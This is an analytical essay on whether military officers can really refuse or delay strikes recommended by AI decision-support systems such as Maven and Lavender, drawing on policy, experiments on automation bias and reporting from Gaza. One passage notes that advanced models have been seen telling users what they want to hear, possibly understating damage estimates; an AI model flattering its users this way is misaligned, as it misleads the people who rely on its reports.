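# The practical ability of officers to refuse or delay AI-recommended actions

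## What it means to refuse or delay a machine's recommendation

An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets, plans or warnings, which a human may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, rank possible targets and suggest ways of attacking them. Autonomous weapons differ because, once a human has activated them, they can select and attack targets with no further human action. With decision support, an officer still has to approve the attack, and military leaders cite this when they defend the technology. Defence Industry Europe reported that during the 2026 campaign against Iran, the American commander said humans keep the final authority over strikes.

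How far officers can use that authority in practice, and what consequences they face when they do, is a separate question. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Opinion divides roughly three ways. Some think officers can and do reject machine advice. Others think the consequences of refusing are so serious that officers have little real choice. A third group fears that making refusal easier would lead officers to reject good advice. Little of the evidence comes from military headquarters, and much of the best comes from medicine, courts and aviation, where professionals also work with automated advice but under different pressures.

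### The systems in use

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a digital mission control platform built around a map display and made by the software company Palantir. Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations around the world) uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out plans to make Maven a "program of record", which would give it stable funding, before the fiscal year ended in September. Bloomberg (2026) also reported that Maven had integrated Anthropic's language model, Claude, and that US forces were using the system widely against Iran.

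Israel's army used a tool called Lavender in Gaza. Journalists at +972 Magazine reported that operators approved its output with very little checking. The army disputes this, saying that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that the magazine's figures are baseless.

### One recommendation, from data to strike

Forces divide targeting into stages in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, finding targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in the mission phase, while decision support systems can flag information, forecast enemy movements or recommend an action at several points in the process. An attack may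 therefore originate in a list that a machine generated long before the mission began.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a detailed hypothetical case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They do not identify the points at which someone could halt the process, but ordinary staff practice suggests where they are.

Analysts begin by asking the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts by nearby civilians about unusual military movement. An analyst can stop a bad recommendation at this point by discarding a doubtful source, but this requires reviewing the sources one by one, which is the work the system is meant to save.

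The system returns a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian buildings. A targeting analyst picks one entry and puts it forward, which is called nomination. Passing over an entry is the easiest refusal in the sequence, since nobody has yet asked for a decision. Nomination has long had formal standards. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page US manual on identifying and approving targets, which warns in bold type that careless work can have "negative strategic repercussions".

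Next the analyst requests strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. In the example, new intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The new option puts civilians at greater risk because the munition on hand has a larger blast radius. The analyst can send the option back or pass it to a superior with their doubts noted.

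A legal officer and the commander with authority to approve the strike weigh that risk against the chance that the target escapes. The legal officer gives advice but, in most Western forces, cannot forbid the strike. The commander can refuse it, delay it or ask for another option. Even after approval, the crew can usually hold fire if the scene does not match the briefing, and the commander can call off the attack until the weapon is released, or even after that with some weapons.

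Several people can stall a recommendation, but the commander, who has the clearest authority to refuse it, comes in near the end. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has already structured the decision by then. The commander sees the option that came through the ranking and cannot refuse or ask for a target that never reached the list.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes the same moment under much greater pressure. An allied force has supplied the model, the confidence score is 0.94, and the commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer's advice. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours working out the target's habits. The scene is an illustration and does not show how often decisions are that rushed.

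### Four kinds of refusal

People use "refusal" for four different acts, each with different negative consequences for the officer. Suppose the system recommends a strike on a building it identifies as a command post.

An officer may reject a machine's recommendation to strike a building. If the building was a command post, the people inside may go on to kill someone, and there will be a record of who refused the strike and when. If it was a clinic, the officer may never be able to prove that the refusal was right, because only the strike would have revealed the error.

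To delay a recommendation, in the strict sense, is to hold it back to get more information, such as another drone pass or a second opinion, without rejecting it. Delay is easier on everyone's pride than refusal because the officer contradicts nobody. If the target is about to move, however, a long enough delay has the same effect as a rejection, without anyone having taken responsibility for rejecting the recommendation.

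The officer may also keep the target but change the plan, by choosing a smaller bomb or a different hour. Staff then have to rework the option and the damage estimate. Colleagues will rarely see this as defiance, but the new plan is not necessarily safer. In the case that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, the quick alternative had the bigger blast.

The fourth act is to attack even though the system warns that civilians are close by or reports low confidence. This is also an override, a term that covers any decision to depart from the system's recommendation, whether it advised action or restraint. Social pressure may well favour this officer, since a headquarters in the middle of a campaign wants targets struck. Any consequences for the officer tend to come later, if civilians die and investigators find the warning in the log. Anyone who wants to make overrides easier has to account for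 this case, because a rule that protects officers who hold back may also protect those who ignore warnings.

### Formal and working vetoes

A formal veto is the authority, on paper, to decline or postpone what the system recommends. It is also a working veto if an officer with good reason to use it could do so in time and without unbearable personal consequences. When a military spokesman says that a human makes the final decision, he establishes only that there is a formal veto.

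The words "with good reason" matter because random refusals benefit nobody. Officers can have good reasons to refuse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that forecasts of human behaviour lack the accurate models that physical laws provide for other predictions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add failures that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models, such as telling users what they want to hear. In a targeting cell, that could mean an understated damage estimate. They are inferring, reasonably, that failures seen in the laboratory could also occur on the battlefield.

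An officer can make two opposite errors. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when available evidence shows it is wrong; Blanchard and Bruun fear that it can reduce the human to a "passive approver". Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. An observer cannot tell from the number of refusals alone which error an officer is making. A commander who accepts 98 recommendations out of 100 may be careless, or may have an excellent system. The observer would need to know how many of the 100 were wrong, and in war that often stays unknown.

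What makes a formal veto hard to use is a mixture of costs:

- Blame: superiors, colleagues or the public may hold the officer responsible for whatever follows the refusal.
- Legal exposure: an investigator or court may examine the decision, and the law asks what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available then.
- Career: the superior who writes the officer's next evaluation may remember the episode.
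- Social standing: refusing can mean contradicting a senior officer, or the team that spent all night building the target.
- Effort: acceptance may take one click, while a refusal usually needs grounds, a written record and an alternative.
- Time: checking uses up minutes that the operation may not have.

A delay that lowers the legal risk may raise the risk that the officer is blamed if the target gets away.

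### What official policy requires

The best-known official formula comes from the US Department of Defense. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must also be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

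The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgment requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. On that reading, an officer could satisfy the directive by setting the conditions beforehand, without a chance to refuse each strike. A Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text does not go that far, and US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

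The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover software that only recommends targets. The most quoted American rule on human judgment therefore does not apply to the tools whose advice an officer might want to refuse. The department's general AI principles of 2020 do call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from personnel, who remain responsible for how they use AI.

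The 2023 wording may not last. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary to ask about safeguards in case a revision curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest known.

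Concerned about AI-generated target lists, the House Armed Services Committee wrote a defence bill that would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's draft would specify what judgment requires: a way for operators to intervene or terminate, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate text had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

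Britain and NATO use looser versions of the American phrase. The British defence ministry's AI rulebook, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", as quoted in The Cove. NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, also as quoted there. Australia has not chosen among its allies' formulas in published doctrine. In practice, according to The Cove, Australian commanders on coalition operations work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool.

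All these formulas require room for judgment, and several hold the person who exercises it responsible. None of them covers whether a superior may hold a refusal against an officer, or who answers for a target that escapes during a delay. The Cove article reminds readers that they can refuse, and proposes unit procedures that might make refusal easier. One would require a second authority to review AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk, with a stated limit on the delay. An officer who wanted more time for such a strike would then not have to ask for it.

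## The view that officers can and do say no

Commanders turn down advice all the time. A staff's job is to make proposals, and a commander who approved every one would be doing the job badly. People who hold this view think software changes little about this. They see the AI as one more adviser, faster than the others and with no rank, so an officer can reject its proposals at least as easily as a captain's.

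Those who hold this view start with the authority humans have over the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Iran campaign, said humans would always decide "when to shoot," among other things, DefenseScoop reported. Taken literally, that covers delaying a strike as well as rejecting it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is that AI supports the targeting process and does not control it.

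Officers also have a duty to refuse bad targets. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, so an officer who holds back a doubtful target is following the law. Officers learn early to doubt their sources, because informants lie and images go out of date, and they can doubt an AI system's confidence score in the same way.

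Supporters can point to the software as well. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that Maven lets users validate the labels its AI models produce, and concludes that it can speed up targeting without loss of judgment. But that conclusion rests on a design feature, which doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the labels. Better evidence comes from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In 2024 it said that it had tried algorithms that recommend weapons and plans of attack, and that their answers "frequently fell short", according to TweakTown's *US military uses AI to carry out air strikes*. The command plainly did reject machine advice, but it was judging a tool, which is easier than refusing a particular strike while the target is moving.

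### The Israeli target room

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, the Israeli legal writers Mimran and Dahan (2024) respond to reports that operators barely checked Lavender's output. They write that this check begins a much longer process. The target an intelligence officer chooses goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise it and sometimes reject it. The lawyers ask whether the target is military and whether the attack would be proportionate.

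The army describes similar checks for the Gospel, another system that proposes targets. It says the Gospel shows analysts the information behind each recommendation so that they can examine the intelligence independently. It also says that operational, legal and intelligence authorities then review the recommendation separately. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), by Mimran, Dahan and two other scholars, adds that commanders may disregard the Gospel's recommendations and that a commander must authorise every target. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, states that military lawyers must sign off on every target, whether a person or a machine generated it.

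A room like this would make refusal fairly easy, because finding fault with targets is part of everyone's job and no one has to object alone. A lawyer whose signature is required also has more power than one who only advises.

These accounts describe a procedure but give no figures for its results. "At times" could mean one target in five or one in five hundred. Mimran advised the army's southern command as a reserve legal officer, so he knows the system firsthand but is not a fully detached observer. Mimran and Dahan recommend using the target room in every case "without exceptions", which leaves open whether every target has gone through it so far. They also concede that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting, when officers are under constant pressure to act.

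A high number of targets also leaves less time to review each one. RUSI says that the lawyers' duty holds even if there are hundreds of targets in a single day, but a team that cleared 200 targets in a twelve-hour day would have less than four minutes for each. Reviewers also have no reason to doubt a machine if they do not know that a finding came from it. The NZ Herald reported that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not show how the intelligence had been derived.

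### What West Point cadets did with wrong advice

Nobody outside the Israeli army can count the target room's rejections, but researchers can test whether people with military training resist bad advice from a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this with a survey experiment that 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Like the cadets, the civilians were 25 or under and had attended university.

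In each round, participants saw an aircraft and had to decide whether it was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. Five of the test rounds were fairly easy, and the other five were harder because the image hid more of the aircraft.

In most rounds, after the participant answered, an AI or a human analyst offered an identification. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. The participant then saw their first answer and either confirmed or changed it. The researchers could measure the effect of the advice by comparing the first and final answers.

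For the main results, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI:

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

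The 3.9% understates how often participants followed wrong advice, because its base includes rounds in which the AI was right. The last row is a better guide because it comes from a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. By this estimate, cadets gave in to wrong advice about one time in twelve, still less than half as often as civilians.

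The 44.4% rejection rate (229 of 516 rounds) is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, and they counted participants as following the advice only if they switched their answer. They describe including only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). The 229 "rejections" therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet sensibly kept it. There were probably many of these, since cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

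Even a cadet who stuck to an answer against the AI's advice may have been confident in the answer rather than distrustful of the system, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the two. So the finding that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often is weak evidence of how either group regards machines.

Other results suggest that the cadets were selective about whose advice they followed. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

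Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training may explain the gap, but they did not test this. The cadets were much better at the task. The civilians got 52% right in practice, barely above guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer. The regression adjusts for practice scores, so skill probably does not explain the whole difference. The civilians also came from several countries and took part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The experiment is good evidence that cadets resist wrong advice fairly well, but weaker evidence that their training is the reason.

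### Trusting one's own eyes

Trainee officers in Australia paid even less attention to the AI. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran a choice experiment, which varies the features of a situation to find which ones change people's decisions. Eighty-one trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy took part in 2024. Each played a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainee could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

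Some clips had text labels like those AI vision software uses to mark and name objects on a screen. Some labels were right and some were wrong. The other clips had no labels. Each trainee saw 12 of the 24 clips.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. After the first round, with 54 trainees, the researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need a label. They darkened and blurred them for a second round with 27 new trainees and again found no significant effect.

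The object in the person's hands did affect decisions. The camera had an unusual shape, and many trainees shot the person holding it. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision in the clear clips was about 94% when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle, and about 32% when the same stranger held the camera. Correct labels did not measurably improve decisions in that series. The trainees decided independently of the machine, but in these clips they would have made better decisions by following its correct labels.

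Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in a shorter article on the same experiment, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, that the trainees relied on their own eyes. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Some found the clips slow and lacking urgency.

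Labels may still influence some people despite this result. The second round had only 27 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. When asked after each blurred clip with a wrong label, trainees said 45% of the time that the label had made their decision worse.

A larger obstacle to applying either experiment to a headquarters is that participants could check the advice against something in front of them. The cadets had a picture of the aircraft and a guide to its features, and Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their main analysis because participants could not verify the answers. The Australian trainees could see the stranger's hands. A commander who receives a target identified from intercepted messages and weeks of surveillance usually has no picture that settles the matter and no initial judgment of their own to stand by. The findings probably apply best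 to an operator watching a live video feed, and much less well to a commander approving a target on a list.

### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate the group from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. Most respondents were between 36 and 55. They were much closer to approving a strike than most cadets and trainees, who are years away from doing so.

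The survey, from October 2023, was a conjoint experiment. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied nine features at random:

- the platform, its purpose, its precision and its autonomy
- civilian casualties, soldiers saved and contribution to the mission
- regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology

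The officers rated their trust in each one from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate the average effect of each feature on trust.

Civilian casualties affected officers' trust in AI the most, with average trust falling to 0.47 for technology that caused the highest number. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was also 0.59 for fully autonomous systems, compared with 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation than under none. Whether an adversary or an ally also had the technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

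The officers' answers suggest that they do not defer to machines without thinking, and Lushenko makes the same point against scholars who expect them to. Selective trust matters for this view because an officer who trusted every system equally would never find a reason to refuse. But the survey did not ask anyone to refuse anything. An officer may distrust a tool and still approve its target because the general wants it struck, or trust the tool and still reject one bad recommendation.

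Lushenko recognizes part of this problem, noting that officers may have no choice about adopting AI if their superiors order it, and that they may show more trust in it than they feel, because subordinates follow the norms their leaders set. The survey also did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

### When refusing costs nothing

In the West Point task, cadets could keep their answer as easily as change it. No superior had endorsed the AI's identification, and no one would bring up the cadet's choice at the next evaluation. No aircraft was waiting for clearance, and nobody would die if the cadet was wrong. The course director offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total for completing the survey, whatever the answers. Of the pressures that can make a veto merely formal, only time pressure was present. The Australian trainees had even less at stake, with 20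 seconds to watch and no consequences afterwards.

The experiments therefore show that cadets can disagree with a machine. A working veto also requires that officers can do so without prohibitive consequences, which the experiments do not show.

People under pressure in combat sometimes override machines, and the results can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Because this crew overrode the system to fire, the case is not evidence that an officer could easily override one to hold back.

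*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, made the task more realistic by using a close replica of an AI decision support system for military targeting. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes an abstract, apparently from the same study, which reports that trust varied with people's predispositions, the stakes they perceived and the information on the interface. If perceived stakes affect trust, results from a task with no stakes may not hold in a real operation. A realistic interface helps, but the pressure against refusing comes mostly from the other people in the headquarters.

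Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with mid-career officers, and separately with teams. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues want future participants to face higher stakes, to test whether they shift blame onto the machine. A study could close the gap by combining these ideas in a graded headquarters exercise, where superiors already watch and assess serving officers.

The system in the exercise would make some wrong recommendations, and officers would be able to find the evidence against each one. Half the officers, chosen at random, could reject or delay a recommendation with one click and without explanation. The other half would face the usual pressures: a superior who had already backed the target, a written justification that went into the exercise report, and a target about to move. Adding these pressures one at a time would show which mattered most.

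The researchers would have to count refusals of good recommendations as well as bad ones, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every error. If both groups stopped about the same share of the wrong recommendations, that would provide the evidence now missing for the view that officers can and do refuse. If the second group stopped a far smaller share, the difference would measure how much the burdens of refusing weaken the veto.

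## The view that refusal costs too much to be a real choice

People who think the veto is mostly nominal expect officers under those pressures to approve many wrong recommendations. They accept that an officer has the authority to refuse, and some accept that a trained officer can often spot a bad target. But they think refusing is so much harder than approving that most officers will approve unless they are almost certain the system is wrong.

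### Which mistake is easier to defend

Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the US Army's leadership centre at Fort Leavenworth, writes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that AI could easily become a shield against personal accountability in a profession where the outcomes of risky decisions shape careers. A commander who trusts his own judgment and errs may look negligent or reckless. If he follows the AI and the result is just as bad, he can say that he used the most advanced tool available. Commanders may not notice that they are using AI this way, because people tend to trust sources that look authoritative and the software presents statistical predictions as if they were firm guidance.

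Suppose an officer cares only about avoiding blame, and a mistaken override brings three times as much blame as a mistaken approval. If the officer puts the chance that the machine is wrong at *p*, the expected blame is 3 × (1 − *p*) for overriding and *p* for approving, so overriding is safer only if *p* is above 75%. With equal blame, the threshold would be 50%. An officer who thought the system was 60% or 70% likely to be wrong would still approve. The factor of three is invented, and real officers also care about the lives at stake. But officers in war often have serious doubts without being nearly certain, and any such imbalance discourages them from refusing on the basis of those doubts.

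The argument applies equally when the AI recommends against a strike. A commander who follows that recommendation has the same excuse if the target escapes, so asymmetric blame favours following the AI whatever it recommends.

Hay names no commander who suffered for overriding an AI system or escaped punishment by following one, and much of the research measuring blame is about doctors. The excuse of having followed an AI system might also fail, since official policy holds people responsible for how they use AI. But even if the excuse wouldn't persuade a court, an officer may follow the machine simply because they expect a superior to be more forgiving.

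### When checking counts as delay

A headquarters can discourage refusal without threatening anyone. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat judgment as a duty or as friction to minimise. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, wrote the essay for the website War on the Rocks. If superiors reward only the number of targets processed, an officer who stops to check scores worse, and the wrong strike that the check prevented goes uncounted. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

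The "triage trap" of the title is that the commander never sees the alternatives the system filtered out, a problem Rosen and Anderson-Samways also raised. Talbert contrasts this with the American Patriot missile crews who contributed to two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. Those crews had human observations that contradicted the automated classification, but they trusted the classification. A commander who sees a single highlighted building may have no other information to weigh against it.

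In a training exercise Talbert took part in, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a role-player who had lowered their head and put on a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's footage a low priority. An analyst found the role-player by rewinding the footage by hand and recognising an uneven walk, but only after another sensor had suggested that the person had left the building. An analyst with a quota to meet might not have rewound the footage.

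In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) reach a similar conclusion from reports of Israeli practice. They argue that speed, cognitive bias and system error can distort oversight until humans have little meaningful part in decisions that the law expects them to make. This can happen even if humans keep their veto.

### Two drone-strike simulations

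*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people deferred to a machine even though disagreeing with it carried no penalty. The first involved 135 university students, and the second 423 American adults who took part online.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph showed whether enemies or civilian allies were there. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol had been on it. Before the task, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike, so that they would take the decisions seriously.

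After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them. Some students had the robot in the room, while everyone else saw a machine on a screen. Participants had been warned by the robot or machine that it could make mistakes, but they did not know its advice was random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Nobody told them during the task whether they had been right.

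| Measure | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the machine disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the machine disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct after the machine disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the machine agreed with them, participants kept their answers at least about 98% of the time. A humanlike robot swayed them only slightly more than a plain device that displayed its answer in a text box. When the plain device disagreed, participants still reversed their answers 65.1% of the time.

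The 41.3% figure may overstate the damage. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants were more willing to reverse wrong answers than right ones. If so, accuracy should have ended at about 45% (still worse than guessing) or higher, unless participants had started out unusually accurate in the rounds where the machine disagreed.

More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more strongly than bad advice to hold back.

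The West Point cadets, by contrast, gave in to wrong advice only about one time in twelve. Both results can hold because the tasks were so different. The cadets could study the aircraft, while the drone participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second. The students who stuck to their answer had rated their confidence in it at about 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed. Military training may explain part of the gap between the studies, but probably not most of it, since civilians who did the cadets' task also resisted most wrong advice. The two teams also counted differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

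A commander approving a name on a list often cannot check the answer either, but can consult analysts and lawyers. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task bears no resemblance to real military threat detection, and they recommend repeating the work with people who have relevant expertise. As in the West Point task, participants faced no consequences for refusing, but the experiments suggest that uncertainty alone can make people defer to the AI, even without pressure from a superior or a deadline.

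### The dispute over Lavender

In the best-known case, Israeli officers could reportedly veto the Lavender system's selections but rarely did. *'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024), the original +972 report, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred selections by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The officers said they were expected to treat Lavender's selections essentially as orders.

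A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and checked only that the target was male. He described himself as having "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval. A check of expected civilian harm still followed. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample's 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants, and B.'s check would have caught only the women among them.

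B. also described constant pressure to produce more targets: "They really shouted at us." On days when too few people scored high enough, he said, the army lowered the threshold. The pressure may have started at the top. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a fiercely critical opinion essay, recounts an exchange published in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. An officer who spent an hour on one name would have added to that shortage.

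Refusing may also have seemed futile, even though it would have mattered a great deal to the family in the house. Another of Abraham's officers said that when a strike did not go ahead, they moved straight on to the next target, with 36,000 more waiting.

This testimony mainly describes pressure for volume, with less about what happened to anyone who refused. Some of the officers also agreed with the policy. One thought verifying junior militants was not worth the time, and B. trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Making refusal easier would have done little to change these two officers' minds.

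The Israeli army (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It said its directives required analysts to examine targets independently and that it assessed the expected civilian harm for each target. The first claim is hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture. In the lecture, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Like the army, he insisted that humans made the decisions.

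Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts partly agree, since both describe software that gathers data before a human approves the result. They differ on how thoroughly anyone vets a target before it goes to the strike team. The army and the officers could both be telling the truth, because the army was citing its directives and the officers were describing their daily work.

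Later reporting strengthened parts of the officers' account without settling the dispute. In December 2024, a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald reported that senior Israeli commanders had argued fiercely, beginning years before the war, about the quality of intelligence gathered by AI. The army went on using the tools despite these doubts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that the Lavender reports challenged many assumptions, but that outsiders cannot fully judge them without access to the army's systems.

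In September 2026, +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* announced a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The film takes its title from the army's acronym for collateral damage. The IDF rejected the allegations on 11 September, saying that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. By 1 October, the army was calling them junior intelligence personnel whose uncorroborated testimony misrepresented the strike process, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026). Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reported that the army also denied having let AI select targets.

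The film has four times as many witnesses as the original article, but they are still anonymous, and some may be the same people. Approval logs showing how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected would be much stronger evidence for either side.

### Making refusal cheaper

If this view is right, reminding officers that they may refuse will change very little. The Israeli army says its directives already required independent checks, but the officers Abraham interviewed say they approved targets in seconds. People who hold this view want armed forces to reduce what officers stand to lose by refusing.

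Talbert would first design the software so that challenging a target is as easy as approving it and the evidence is quick to reach. If questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, officers will tend to approve. Before authorising a strike, the decision-maker would also have to state in one sentence why the target qualifies at that moment, and pause if they could not. Talbert would hide the system's confidence score until the analyst had recorded a judgment and, where staffing allowed, would assign finding targets and authorising strikes to different people.

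These measures take time and people, and Talbert concedes that they could become empty rituals or be impractical in missile defence, where seconds matter. They would also fail in a headquarters that still rewarded only speed. Hay therefore wants leaders to question AI openly in front of their subordinates, so that juniors learn they can do the same. He also wants the Army to test officers with these tools under fatigue and stress at its combat training centres. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate before they receive the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request.

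Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes much further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states met several conditions, including limiting operations to a speed and scale that users could mentally keep up with. The whole force would then have to slow down, so an individual officer would no longer stand out for asking for more time.

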